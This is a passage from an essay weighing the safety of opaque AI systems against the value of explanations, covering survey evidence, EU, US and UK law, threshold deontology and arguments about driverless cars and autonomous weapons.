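| A human is involved in the decision | 27.2 |
| Rejected applicants can have a human review the decision | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| The system gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

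An explanation therefore affected people's choices about as much as a nine-percentage-point cut in wrongful rejections. Wang and colleagues warn against treating this as an exact exchange rate, but the result suggests that job seekers would accept some extra mistakes in return for an explanation. Mistakes by these systems could wrongly deny them an interview but would not endanger their lives.

The experiment also tested why people value these features. Job seekers didn't care more about appeals or explanations when the system made more mistakes, though they should have cared more about appeals if they wanted them only to correct mistakes. This fits the view that people also want to be treated with respect, which is one of the moral arguments for a right to explanation. But job seekers may have doubted that an appeal would work in a system that made so many mistakes. The choices were also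 hypothetical, and participants gave up nothing by asking for an appeal.

In a smaller survey, Keswani and colleagues asked 150 Americans to choose between an AI that reasons as a thoughtful person would, one that explains itself accurately but reasons in an unfamiliar way, and one that can't accurately say how it reached its output. A clear majority chose the first in 5 of 16 fields, including moral dilemmas, bail, medical allocation and military targeting. But the researchers told people that all three systems were equally accurate, so they could choose the first without giving up any accuracy. The survey shows that people have this preference, but not how many deaths or wrong diagnoses they would accept to satisfy it. When asked separately about self-driving cars and kidney allocation, most rated accuracy as essential.

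### How safe people want self-driving cars to be

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu surveyed 499 people and estimated that the public would tolerate self-driving cars only if they were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. In the two-car example, where human drivers cause 100 deaths a year, that would mean 20 to 25 deaths, so people with this standard would reject both E and S and keep human drivers.

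*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) surveyed 4,566 Americans in three studies. In the first, only 11 per cent said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10 per cent safer than the average driver. In the third, on average, people wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79 per cent of drivers, but a human taxi driver to be safer than only 68 per cent.

People demand so much safety from self-driving cars partly because they overrate their own driving. Half of those in the first study thought that at least 66 per cent of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The better people thought they drove, the safer they wanted the car to be. Shariff and colleagues then told some people about this common mistake. They rated their own driving lower and accepted less safe taxi drivers, but hardly changed how safe they wanted self-driving cars to be.

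None of these studies varied whether anyone could explain the car's decisions, so they can't show how much of the extra demand is due to opacity. People might demand just as much from a car like E. The same researchers' earlier paper, *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2017), lists opacity as one of three psychological obstacles to adoption, along with ethical dilemmas and overreactions to accidents.

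### Whether preferences settle what is right

A preference that depends on a factual mistake is a poor guide to policy. If residents reject S because most of them wrongly believe they are much safer than average, the council should correct the mistake before it counts their votes. Some preferences would lead to more harm even if people had the facts right. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment in which people preferred a vaccine with a 2 per cent chance of not working to one with a 1 per cent chance of not working and a 0.01 per cent chance of causing harm. They accepted a higher overall risk because they disliked the idea that something meant to protect them might hurt them.

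A person may reasonably make that choice about their own vaccine, but imposing it on others is harder to justify. Someone who drives instead of riding in S also puts pedestrians at risk, and residents who vote to keep human drivers are choosing a system that kills more of their neighbours.

Majorities can also be wrong in the other direction. Even if 92 per cent of residents would accept an unexplained system for allocating kidneys, as the jurors did, their acceptance would not address the concern of a patient who suspected it had passed her over because of her ethnicity. Rights exist partly to protect people in her position when most others are content.

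Public preferences still matter to the council, because residents are entitled to a say in what drives on their streets and because a safer car prevents deaths only if people are willing to use it. The juries are also a better source of reasons than a poll, because the jurors heard objections and had to explain their votes. But the council would have to judge whether those reasons were good, which it can't do by counting votes.

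### Laws that require reasons

People who build and use AI in banks have less freedom to choose between accuracy and explanation. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed twenty finance professionals, who treated both accuracy and legal compliance as non-negotiable. A bank that is legally required to give reasons can't give up explanations for a small gain in accuracy.

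In the European Union, the main source of that duty is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone if these have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as when the person consents, but people can then usually demand human intervention and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Recital 71, an introductory passage, mentions a right to an explanation of the particular decision, but recitals aren't binding, and van der Veer and colleagues note that lawmakers had removed that right from the binding articles. Lawyers therefore disagreed for years about whether it existed.

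In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice largely settled whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check suggested that she might not pay. The court held that Article 15 entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data to reach the result. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. If the agency claimed that the information was a trade secret, it would have to show it to a regulator or court, which would weigh the two sides' interests.

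The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result. Even a bank with an opaque system could do this, for example by telling Ana that she would have got the loan with debts of $16,000. An explanation that merely fitted the decision would be harder to defend, since the court asked for the principles the agency had actually applied. The ruling therefore makes it risky to rely on the less faithful kinds of post-hoc explanation, though it does not ban opaque systems.

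Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a decision that relies on certain high-risk AI systems seriously affects someone. That person can ask the organisation that used the system what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies even when a human makes the final decision. It covers systems used in hiring, credit, public benefits and law enforcement, among others.

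Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 applied from 2 August 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules on high-risk systems, including those that determine which systems count as high-risk, to as late as December 2027 for the systems on this list. That delay would leave the right with little practical effect, because the right covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. It is also unclear how much an organisation would have to explain. An employer might tell a rejected applicant that it interviewed only the top fifth of applicants and that its software ranked them in the bottom fifth. That describes the software's role, but a court might well ask why the applicant ranked so low.

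American lenders have had a similar duty since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific main reasons, or tell applicants that they can ask for them. Stating that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. Under the official commentary on the regulations, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, stated that lenders still have this duty when they use an algorithm that they cannot understand because it is too complex.

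However, the duty requires little detail. According to the same commentary, a lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Giving "length of residence" as a reason can be enough, even if the lender doesn't add that the applicant had lived at the address for too short a time. Ana might learn that her debts counted against her, but not how much she would have to pay off.

### Laws that require performance

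Regulators judge medical devices mainly by whether they work. In the United States, makers of the riskiest devices must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reasonable assurance that the devices are safe and effective. Most AI devices reach the market by an easier route, in which the maker shows that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Neither route requires anyone to explain how the software reached a particular diagnosis.

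The easier route often requires less than the trials London recommended, because a maker may be able to show equivalence with tests on past scans. Good results on past records can be misleading, as they were with the pneumonia model.

One part of American law treats explanation as an alternative to this kind of approval. Since 2016, some software that advises doctors has not counted as a medical device if doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations and do not have to rely mainly on them. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for this exemption. A program that lists the guidelines and test results behind its advice may avoid FDA review, while an opaque program giving similar advice needs it. The reasoning is that a doctor can catch the first program's mistakes, but that may be too optimistic given how often people fail to tell good advice from bad.

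Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also sets a performance standard. It requires ministers to publish safety principles meant to ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and make the roads safer overall. The government has planned to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

This standard is stricter than requiring a system to beat the average driver. Suppose 50 people a year would die on the city's roads if everyone drove carefully and competently. S, with 40 deaths, would meet the standard, but E, with 60, would fail it. Yet E would save 40 lives a year compared with the city's actual drivers, and it could explain its crashes. If S were not available, applying the standard would leave the driving to humans, who are more dangerous than E.

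The Act does provide for some explanation, through inspectors who investigate incidents to find out what caused them and reduce the risk of more, but not to decide who was to blame. It also makes a company answerable for how each authorised vehicle drives, and a 2018 law generally makes insurers pay people injured by a self-driving car. A victim's family would therefore have someone to hold responsible and could get compensation, but they would have no right to know why the car failed to stop if the inspectors could not find out.

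### One principle or separate histories

These laws seem to require reasons when an institution judges a person, as when a bank refuses a loan, and evidence of safety when a product might physically injure someone. The jurors similarly distinguished hospitals from employers and the police. Article 86 also fits this pattern, since it leaves out systems that manage the safety of road traffic and does not extend to medical devices or cars in general.

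| Law | What it mainly requires | Could an opaque system comply? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | An explanation of the logic, and a chance to contest the decision | Probably, if tests show what would have changed the result |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Unclear until courts interpret it |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The main reasons for refusing credit | Only if the lender can identify the factors that counted |
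| US medical device law | Evidence of safety and effectiveness, or equivalence to an existing device | Yes |
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Driving at least as safe as that of careful and competent people | Yes |

But lawmakers did not start from this principle. They wrote each law in response to a different problem, without comparing the value of an explanation with the value of a life. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating against women. Two years later it also banned discrimination by race and required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Article 22 of the GDPR goes back to a French law of 1978, which reflected a fear that computers would judge people by their profiles. Congress gave the FDA its main powers over medical devices in 1976, after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, had injured many women.

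Because these rules have separate origins, they differ in ways that the principle can't explain. American lenders must give reasons for refusing credit whether a person or a machine decides, as Robbins and Zerilli and colleagues think they should. Article 22 applies only when software decides alone. Software that ranks patients for emergency care is on the list for Article 86, but software that looks for a stroke on a brain scan generally isn't, although a mistake by either could kill someone.

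The rules for hiring vary even more. In the United States, a borrower who is refused a loan can demand reasons, but a rejected job applicant has no general right to them, even if similar software made both decisions. New York City requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias and to notify candidates. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but Wang and colleagues point out that the employer doesn't have to provide one. So the city guarantees an audit, which job seekers in their experiment valued least, but not an explanation or human review, which they valued more.

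## How large must a safety gain be to outweigh the loss of explanation?

None of these laws sets a number of lives that would justify giving up an explanation. A council that wants to decide similar cases consistently needs a more general rule. An obvious kind of rule sets a minimum safety gain, and there are four main candidates for such a rule.

| Rule | Choice in the two-car example |
|---|---|
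| Always take the safer system | S |
| Never give up explanation | E |
| Give explanation a value in lives, and take the safer system if it saves more than that | S, if explanation is worth fewer than 20 lives a year |
| Keep explanation unless the safety gain reaches a fixed threshold | S, if the threshold is 20 lives a year or lower |

### Always take the safer system

This rule is simple, and in the two-car example it saves 20 lives a year. But it applies however small the gain is. If S caused 59.9 deaths a year instead of 40, the council would still have to choose it, even though over ten years only one fewer person would die than under E, and 599 families would never learn why the car had failed to stop.

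If the safer system were always chosen, however small the safety gain, explanations could affect the choice only when two systems were exactly equally safe, which hardly ever happens. Someone who values explanations only for the harm they prevent can accept this rule. But under it, the view that people can be owed a reason even for a correct decision would almost never affect which system is chosen.

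### Never give up explanation

The opposite rule gives explanation lexical priority over safety, which means that no gain in safety, however large, can outweigh a loss of explanation. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) gives examples of lexical priority from moral philosophy. Kant held that people must keep their promises whatever the consequences, and Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person.

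A council that followed this rule would choose E even if S caused no deaths. Sixty people a year would then die to keep deaths explainable, although S would have left none to explain. The council could apply the rule only to systems that kill people, but it would still have to choose E, with its 60 deaths a year, if S caused just one.

Lexical priority, on which no amount of one thing can outweigh another, is easier to accept when it protects lives. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* discusses the principle that no number of mild headaches could outweigh one innocent life, which some philosophers regard as common sense. A ban on giving up explanation for safety would protect explanations even if any number of lives were lost as a result.

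Absolute rules are also hard to apply when people are uncertain. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) describes a skier who is about to kill several people. Someone could save them by killing the skier, but doesn't know whether the skier is threatening them on purpose. If it is absolutely wrong to kill a person who threatens others by accident, how sure must the rescuer be that the threat is deliberate?

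The council would face a similar question, because E's engineers can't be certain of explaining every crash. Huemer describes three ways to apply an absolute rule to uncertain cases, and each would cause problems for the council:

- **Refuse any system that might leave a death unexplained.** This would rule out E as well as S. It would also rule out human drivers, since a driver who dies in a crash can't explain it.
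- **Refuse only systems that are certain to leave deaths unexplained.** Researchers might one day find a way to explain S, so the rule would hardly ever apply.
- **Set a limit on the risk.** Suppose the limit is a 10 per cent chance of an unexplained death, and installing E in either of two districts carries a 6 per cent chance. The chance of at least one unexplained death across both is 1 − 0.94², or 11.6 per cent. The council could install E in either district but not in both.

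Huemer uses criminal trials to show how quickly such limits are reached. Suppose the limit on the risk of punishing an innocent person is 10 per cent, and courts are extremely cautious, convicting only when the chance of innocence is 0.01 per cent or less. If every case carried a 0.01 per cent chance of innocence, the chance that at least one convicted person was innocent would pass 10 per cent after about 1,050 convictions, and the courts would have to stop convicting people.

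One reply is to limit the risk to each individual instead of the total risk. Huemer answers with the example of a soldier who can end a war in two ways. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent non-combatant. Or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. Each resident of those cities has a 10 per cent chance of dying, so under a 10 per cent limit he could not shoot the brother and would have to destroy a city.

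A better reply starts by representing priority without infinite values. If a death has infinite disvalue, then any chance of causing one does too. Smith gives the example of a doctor choosing between three medicines that carry a 20 per cent, a 1 per cent and a one-in-100-million risk of killing the patient. Infinite disvalue would make all three equally bad, although the doctor should obviously choose the last. Chad Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Moral priorities under risk*, proposed measuring different kinds of value on separate scales and ignoring negligible risks. Smith develops this idea, but holds that whether a risk is negligible depends on how abnormal the event would be, not how improbable.

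The council could then ignore the chance that a bizarre event would make one of E's crashes impossible to explain, and still refuse S, whose crashes normally can't be explained. This may well make lexical priority consistent, but it doesn't make putting explanation first more attractive, because the council would still choose E over a version of S that killed nobody.

### Put a price on explanation

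Anyone who uses an exchange rate treats explanation as a pro tanto reason, meaning one that always counts but that other reasons can outweigh. Even without knowing the exact rate, the council can see that choosing E over S means valuing explanation at 20 lives a year or more, and choosing S means valuing it at 20 or less.

It is easier to judge this price for a single death. Suppose that an unexplained death counts as one death plus an extra amount, u, for the missing explanation. S causes 40 unexplained deaths and E causes 60 explained ones, so they are equally bad if:

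40 × (1 + u) = 60

This gives u = 0.5. A council that chooses E for the sake of bereaved families must therefore consider two missing explanations at least as bad as one more death. That is hard to defend, because it means letting one person die so that two families can learn why a car failed to stop. Explanations may also matter to injured people and other residents, but their interests would have to add a great deal to justify E.

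The same method gives sensible answers in extreme cases. If S caused no deaths, it would be the better choice however much weight we gave to a missing explanation. If it caused 59.9, E would be better even if a missing explanation counted as only one five-hundredth of a death.

An exchange rate also works well with uncertainty. Huemer suggests multiplying the weight of a reason by the probability that it applies. Suppose the council values explanation at 24 lives a year, and so would choose E. If it then learned that researchers had a one-in-four chance of finding a way to explain S's decisions, the expected loss would fall to 0.75 × 24, or 18 lives a year, and the council should choose S.

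A council that chose E would be accepting 20 more deaths even if it refused to say how many lives an explanation is worth, a comparison some people may find offensive. A more serious objection is that lives and explanations may have no common scale. Anthony Ellis (1992), in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, argues that if an act is wrong in itself, its wrongness doesn't depend on any goal, whereas the reason to save lives does. If the bank owes Ana an answer simply out of respect, it is unclear how anyone could convert that respect into a fraction of a life. Surveys like the one of job seekers can produce a number, but what people would accept in exchange for an explanation doesn't establish what others owe them.

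An exchange rate may also protect explanation too little. If small benefits count, slightly shortening enough journeys could outweigh explaining every death in the city. The council could prevent this by counting only serious harms against explanation, but that would give explanation lexical priority over convenience.

### Set a threshold

Many people would want the council to keep explanations when the safety gain is small and give them up when it is large. Threshold deontology has this structure. *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander, 2000) describes it as the view that nobody may kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but that doing so is permissible or even mandatory if it would save enough people. Similarly, the council could keep explanations unless the safer system would save at least 20 lives a year.

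A fixed threshold can give contradictory results. Suppose the threshold is 20 lives a year, and ten cities could each save 3 lives a year by choosing the safer system over the more explicable one. Every city must refuse the safer system because its own gain is below 20. But if the national government makes one decision for all ten cities, the gain is 30 lives a year and it must accept the safer system, even though the cars, the streets and the people at risk are the same.

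An exchange rate avoids this problem if the value of explanation grows with the number of cities. If explanation is worth 2 lives a year in each city, every city should accept S because 3 is more than 2, and the government should accept it because 30 is more than 20. If explanation is worth 4 lives a year in each city, the cities and the government should all refuse.

Huemer finds the same fault in a theory about charity. A donor has $20,000 and can give it to the poor or support two struggling artists, who need $10,000 each. The theory holds that a chance of a new masterpiece outweighs any amount of ordinary poverty relief if that chance is above a certain threshold. Each artist's chance of producing one is just below the threshold, but the chance that at least one will succeed is above it. The theory therefore implies that it would be a mistake to support either artist, but that the donor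 should support both.

The length of a contract can cause the same contradiction. If the council requires a decision to save at least 20 lives in total, it must refuse a one-month contract for S, which would save fewer than two, but accept a ten-year contract, which would save 200.

The cities could not solve the problem by counting the lives saved in cities that had already accepted S. The seventh city to accept would bring the total to 21 and meet the threshold, but only after the first six had broken the rule.

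A threshold of 20 lives per million residents would work better. If each city had a million people, the cities and the government would all refuse S. But a country of 300 million people would have to refuse a system that saved 5,700 lives a year, because that is only 19 per million. Cities could still disagree with the government. If S saved 30 lives in one of the ten cities and none in the others, that city would accept it, but the government would refuse it because the average gain was only 3 per million.

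The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes a related puzzle from Alexander. Suppose killing an innocent person would save one life too few to meet the threshold. Pulling another person into danger may then become permissible, because the killing would now save enough people. Similarly, if S saved only 19 lives, the council could reach the threshold of 20 by letting E become slightly more dangerous.

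### Why 20 lives and not 19?

Critics also argue that any threshold is arbitrary. Ellis imagines terrorists who will kill their hostages unless you murder someone. Act 1 is murdering one person to save one, Act 2 is murdering one to save two, and so on up to Act 400. Someone who thinks Act 1 is wrong and Act 400 is right has to explain where the change happens, and Ellis thinks threshold deontologists can't justify any answer.

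A common reply is that a vague boundary can still be real. No exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, but some people are clearly bald. Likewise, it could be clearly wrong to give up explanation to save one life in ten years and clearly right to give it up to save 60 lives a year, even without an exact threshold.

Ellis accepts that the change may be gradual, but objects that a vague range can be as arbitrary as an exact point. Why should the range be 10 to 25 lives and not 50 to 100? People's agreement about colours settles roughly where red turns into orange, but agreement can't settle a moral question, because people must be able to criticise the morality of their own group.

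Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, accepts a range of gains within which either choice is permissible. The council might have to choose E if the gain is below 10 lives and S if it is above 25, and be free to choose either in between. Cook would find the limits by averaging people's considered moral judgements, and allows them to differ between cultures. This method gives the council a way to find a number, but it makes it hard for anyone to argue that the majority has put the threshold in the wrong place.

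Comparing wrongs can narrow the range, though it doesn't give an exact number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of threshold deontology in which more serious wrongs have higher thresholds, so it takes much more to justify stepping on a baby than on a snail. The philosopher Thomas Nagel suggested fifty lives as an example of what could justify killing an innocent person. Leaving a death unexplained is much less serious than killing someone, so it should take far fewer lives to justify each missing explanation. A vague threshold doesn't help with the ten cities, however, because 3 is clearly below a range of 10 to 25 and 30 is clearly above it.

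Michael Moore (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, replies to Alexander that people should follow the more stringent obligation on both sides of the threshold. On this view, the duty to explain is stronger than the duty to save a few people but weaker than the duty to save many, and the threshold is the point where the two duties are equally strong. This explains why there is a threshold, but it makes the rule look like a rate for trading explanation against lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that threshold deontology risks collapsing into a kind of consequentialism. A council could accept that risk to get a consistent rule, provided it also gave explanation more weight as the number of unexplained deaths grew.

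Ellis's own solution is to treat moral requirements more like laws. Legislators can use a law's purpose to find a reasonable range and then choose an arbitrary point within it. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour can be sensible even if nobody can show that 31 would be worse. The council could likewise publish the required safety gain in advance, so that companies knew what they had to achieve. To do this, it would have to say what explanations are for, and Ellis thinks people would have to give up the idea that some acts are wrong in themselves.

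Overriding a duty can also create new obligations, even when the threshold is met. *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)* (Johnson 2019) compares two people who each save a net 10,000 lives. Claudia gives a million dollars to charity, while Janik has to kill an innocent bystander to reach the detonator of a bomb. Claudia can be proud, but Janik should feel a kind of remorse even though the killing was right, and may owe some form of reparation. A council that was right to choose S might likewise owe bereaved families an acknowledgement of what it couldn't tell them and a continued effort to find out.

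### When the gap changes over time

So far, the gap between E and S has stayed at 20 deaths a year. But engineers who can find E's faults may be able to correct them. Suppose this reduces E's deaths by 15 per cent a year, while S's stay at 40.

| Year | Deaths under E | Deaths under S | Total under E | Total under S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 51 | 40 | 111 | 80 |
| 3 | 43 | 40 | 154 | 120 |
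| 4 | 37 | 40 | 191 | 160 |
| 5 | 31 | 40 | 223 | 200 |
| 6 | 27 | 40 | 249 | 240 |
| 7 | 23 | 40 | 272 | 280 |

E becomes the safer system in year four, and its cumulative deaths fall below S's in year seven. A council that always chose the safer system would therefore choose S if it looked six years ahead and E if it looked seven years ahead. Choosing E would still do serious harm, because 34 more people would have died by the end of year three than under S, and saving other people later would not make up for their deaths.

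The result also depends on S never improving, which is unlikely, because developers can retrain an opaque system on new data without understanding it. If deaths fall by the same percentage every year, then:

total deaths over all future years = deaths in the first year ÷ annual rate of improvement

E's total is 60 ÷ 0.15, or 400. If S improved by 5 per cent a year, its total would be 40 ÷ 0.05, or 800, and E's running total would still fall below S's, but not until year eleven. If S improved by 10 per cent a year, its total would also be 400, and E's running total would never fall below S's, even though E would cause fewer deaths each year from year nine. The argument for E therefore requires explanations to make it improve much faster than S. Nobody has measured these rates for comparable explicable and opaque cars. E's progress might also slow once engineers had corrected the obvious faults.

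The city could also use S for three years and then switch to E. About 237 people would die over seven years, fewer than if the city used either system throughout. But this would work only if engineers could keep improving E while the city was using S, for example because another city had installed E.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves in which self-driving cars learn from the miles they drive, so putting them on the road earlier makes them safer sooner. Kalra and Groves modelled 500 possible futures for American roads. In one, cars that were 10 per cent safer than human drivers went on sale in 2020, became about 90 per cent safer by 2035 and saved 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators waited until 2040 for nearly perfect cars, which saved 580,000 lives by 2070. Waiting did not save more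 lives in the long term in any of the 500 futures.

The cars in the study's early scenario are 10 per cent safer than human drivers, which would mean 90 deaths a year in the two-car example. E and S are both much safer than that, so the study supports installing either one instead of keeping human drivers until someone builds an explicable car as safe as S. It gives no direct reason to prefer S to E, because it compares earlier with later deployment rather than opaque with explicable cars. If engineers learned more from each of E's crashes than from each of S's, the importance of early learning could even favour E.

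The figures depend on assumptions about how quickly the cars improve and how soon people buy them. RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse was president of a self-driving vehicle company at the time, and says this did not influence the report.

Kalra thought the right time to start selling self-driving cars was probably somewhere between when they become slightly safer than people and when they are nearly perfect. She warned that a public backlash against a crash could halt the industry, even if the car was relatively safe. A backlash might be more likely if nobody could explain the crash. If residents went back to driving themselves for one year after such a crash, 60 more people would die than if they had kept S, cancelling out three years of S's original advantage over E.

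## Are there decisions that no safety gain can justify leaving unexplained?

With a threshold or an exchange rate, the council's choice depends on how many people a system would save. The council could instead choose based on the kind of decision the system makes. It might accept an opaque system for driving but refuse one for sending people to jail, however many lives the second would save. It would then need a principle for telling the two kinds of decision apart.

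### Decisions that call for an explanation

One possible answer draws on Robbins's principle that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. For example, a girl who hits her brother owes her father an explanation, but if she suddenly starts dancing, she can say she doesn't know why.

Robbins applies the principle strictly, holding that anyone who makes a harmful decision without being able to explain it is doing wrong. On this view, people should make such decisions themselves or use software with hand-written rules, not machine learning. Taken literally, this forbids system S, because its decisions can kill, and would forbid it even if E killed ten times as many people.

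Robbins is more lenient about medicine. One system that passes the test listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It is 93 per cent accurate, compared with 73 per cent for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster on average. Robbins argues that it can't cause harm, because without it nobody would have noticed the arrests it misses. But that is true only if operators still listen as carefully as before. If they come to rely on the software, as Robbins worries in a footnote, some patients whose cardiac arrest an operator would have noticed will die. Robbins also permits software that classifies moles as cancerous or harmless, although a missed cancer can kill. So the possibility of harm can't be the only thing that separates the permitted systems from the forbidden ones.

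### The catch

Robbins also sees a problem with requiring machine learning systems to explain their decisions. People can use an explanation only if they can tell acceptable reasons from unacceptable ones, and in that case they could write the acceptable reasons into ordinary software instead.

An explanation might instead reveal something new, such as a link between a particular eye colour and a disease. Robbins replies that doctors could test the link and, if it was real, add it to the ordinary software.

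But people can judge reasons without being able to program them. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, points out that people can tell whether someone has identified a cat on the right basis, or whether a driver acted for good reasons, but can't write rules that would do either job. Developers turned to machine learning because of this difficulty.

Even a complete list of acceptable considerations would leave something to learn. Suppose a bank decides that only income, debts, savings and payment history may count. It still has to decide whether to refuse people whose debts are half their income or only those above 60 per cent, and how much in savings should make up for a late payment. An interpretable model could learn this from past loans, and the bank's staff could read what it had learned and object to it. The catch therefore applies only if there is no option between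 hand-written rules and opaque systems.

Robbins (2025) makes a better argument in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*. Machine learning is most useful for patterns that people can't put into words, so an explanation in words is a kind of translation. Nobody can check that translation for an opaque system because nobody can read the original pattern, just as someone who knows no German can't tell whether "have a nice day" is a good translation of a German sentence. This is a strong objection to post-hoc explanations, but it doesn't apply to interpretable models, which Robbins recommends wherever people need to understand a decision.

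### Outputs that people can check

The 2025 article also suggests a better reason for treating moles differently from loans. Some outputs are verifiable, meaning people can independently check whether they are right. A biopsy shows whether a mole is cancerous, so the doctor can check the diagnosis without knowing why the software flagged the mole. In a game, the result can show whether a move was good. When DeepMind's AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, people thought one of its moves was strange until they saw how the game developed.

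Other outputs cannot be verified. If software picks someone as the best candidate for a job and that person does well, a rejected candidate might still have done better. Hiring committees therefore argue about which achievements should count, and Robbins concludes that people have to evaluate the considerations behind a decision, which an opaque system hides.

The distinction is useful, but many systems fall on both sides of it. Suppose software examines 1,000 moles, 50 of them cancerous, and flags 105, including 45 of the cancers. Biopsies will correct the 60 false alarms but won't reveal the five missed cancers, because nobody biopsies a mole that the software has classified as harmless.

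A bank learns whether the people it lends to repay, but not whether the applicants it refuses would have. A court that jails someone before trial won't learn whether that person would have committed a crime if released. In both cases, the institution can't check for the mistake that most harms the person it is judging.

It also matters when a decision can be checked. After a crash, people can usually tell that system S should have braked, but a doctor can order a biopsy before starting treatment. Robbins's argument depends on checks made before anyone acts, because the check is supposed to give someone control over what happens.

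### Can a machine act for the right reasons?

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser drew a different line in a 2015 argument about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. They wanted an objection to these weapons that would hold even if the technology became excellent, and that would not apply equally to driverless cars.

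Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) sets out the first of two arguments by Purves and colleagues. They argue that no weapon could exercise moral judgement, because it would need moral judgement reduced to a list of rules, and people can't do that. They cite John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that however carefully someone wrote a moral code, applying it mechanically would seem wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgement depends on general principles at all. Even philosophers who believe in moral rules, such as Mill, accept that people need judgement to apply them.

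The argument's weak point is its assumption that machines need a list of principles. Philosophical Disquisitions notes that machine learning lets a system learn patterns from examples without anyone stating the principles.

The part of the argument about people is more convincing, and it counts against Robbins's catch. If nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules, people who can recognise a good reason for a decision may still be unable to program a computer to act on it.

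The second objection does not depend on rules. Purves and colleagues argue that even if a weapon made exactly the decisions a good soldier would make, it would not make them for the right reasons, because it can't regard anything as a reason. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, explains that Purves and colleagues start from just war theory, a tradition of thought about when and how people may fight. It requires a state that goes to war to have the right intention. They extend this requirement to every life-and-death decision soldiers make during the war.

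Purves and colleagues illustrate this with a sociopathic soldier. He joins the army when his country is defending itself against an invasion, perhaps because he loves following orders. He kills many enemy soldiers, neither enjoying their suffering nor seeing it as bad. He never attacks civilians or uses more force than the rules allow, though not for moral reasons. Purves and colleagues think that anyone troubled by sending this man to fight should be just as troubled by sending an autonomous weapon. They add that an army may be unable to keep out every sociopath, but that this is different from choosing to fight its wars with sociopaths.

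Part of the unease may come from doubt that such a man would keep obeying the rules when nobody was watching. The example assumes he would, and a civilian in a war zone might then prefer him to a decent soldier who makes more mistakes. In an example from Philosophical Disquisitions, a human soldier with sound moral judgement is slow and picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, while a weapon that can't act on moral reasons does so 5 per cent of the time.

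Human soldiers also act for bad reasons, such as revenge. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that a weapon that can't act for the wrong reasons is morally preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones. On this view, the right-reasons argument favours human soldiers only if they are certain to act for the right reasons.

This reply is too favorable to opaque weapons. A neural network can't hate anyone, but it might learn from its training data to treat men of a certain ethnicity as likely fighters. It would then kill people based on their ethnicity, as a racist soldier would, and nobody could discover this by inspecting the network.

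The right-reasons argument also gives little reason to require explanations, because it is about who or what may decide to kill. Even if engineers could trace every decision an autonomous weapon made, the weapon would still not regard human life as a reason to hold its fire, so Purves and colleagues would object to it as much as before.

### Weapons, cars and landmines

Purves and colleagues are more favourable to driverless cars. They distinguish factual mistakes (not seeing a cyclist), practical mistakes (braking too late) and moral mistakes (putting the wrong person at risk). They expect the benefit of driverless cars to come from making fewer factual and practical mistakes than people do, and avoiding those mistakes requires no moral judgement.

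Dombrovszki replies that self-driving cars sometimes have to make decisions about life and death too, so the objection applies to them as well. Cars face many of the same practical difficulties as autonomous weapons. They have to understand a police officer's hand signals, for example, and anticipate drivers who break the rules. Dombrovszki thinks philosophers treat these difficulties as problems to solve in cars but as reasons to ban weapons.

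Still, an autonomous weapon decides to kill someone when it works as intended, whereas a car usually kills when something has gone wrong. That is a good reason to worry more about weapons. But this difference depends on what people use the machine for, not on whether the machine has reasons, since neither machine cares about the people it kills.

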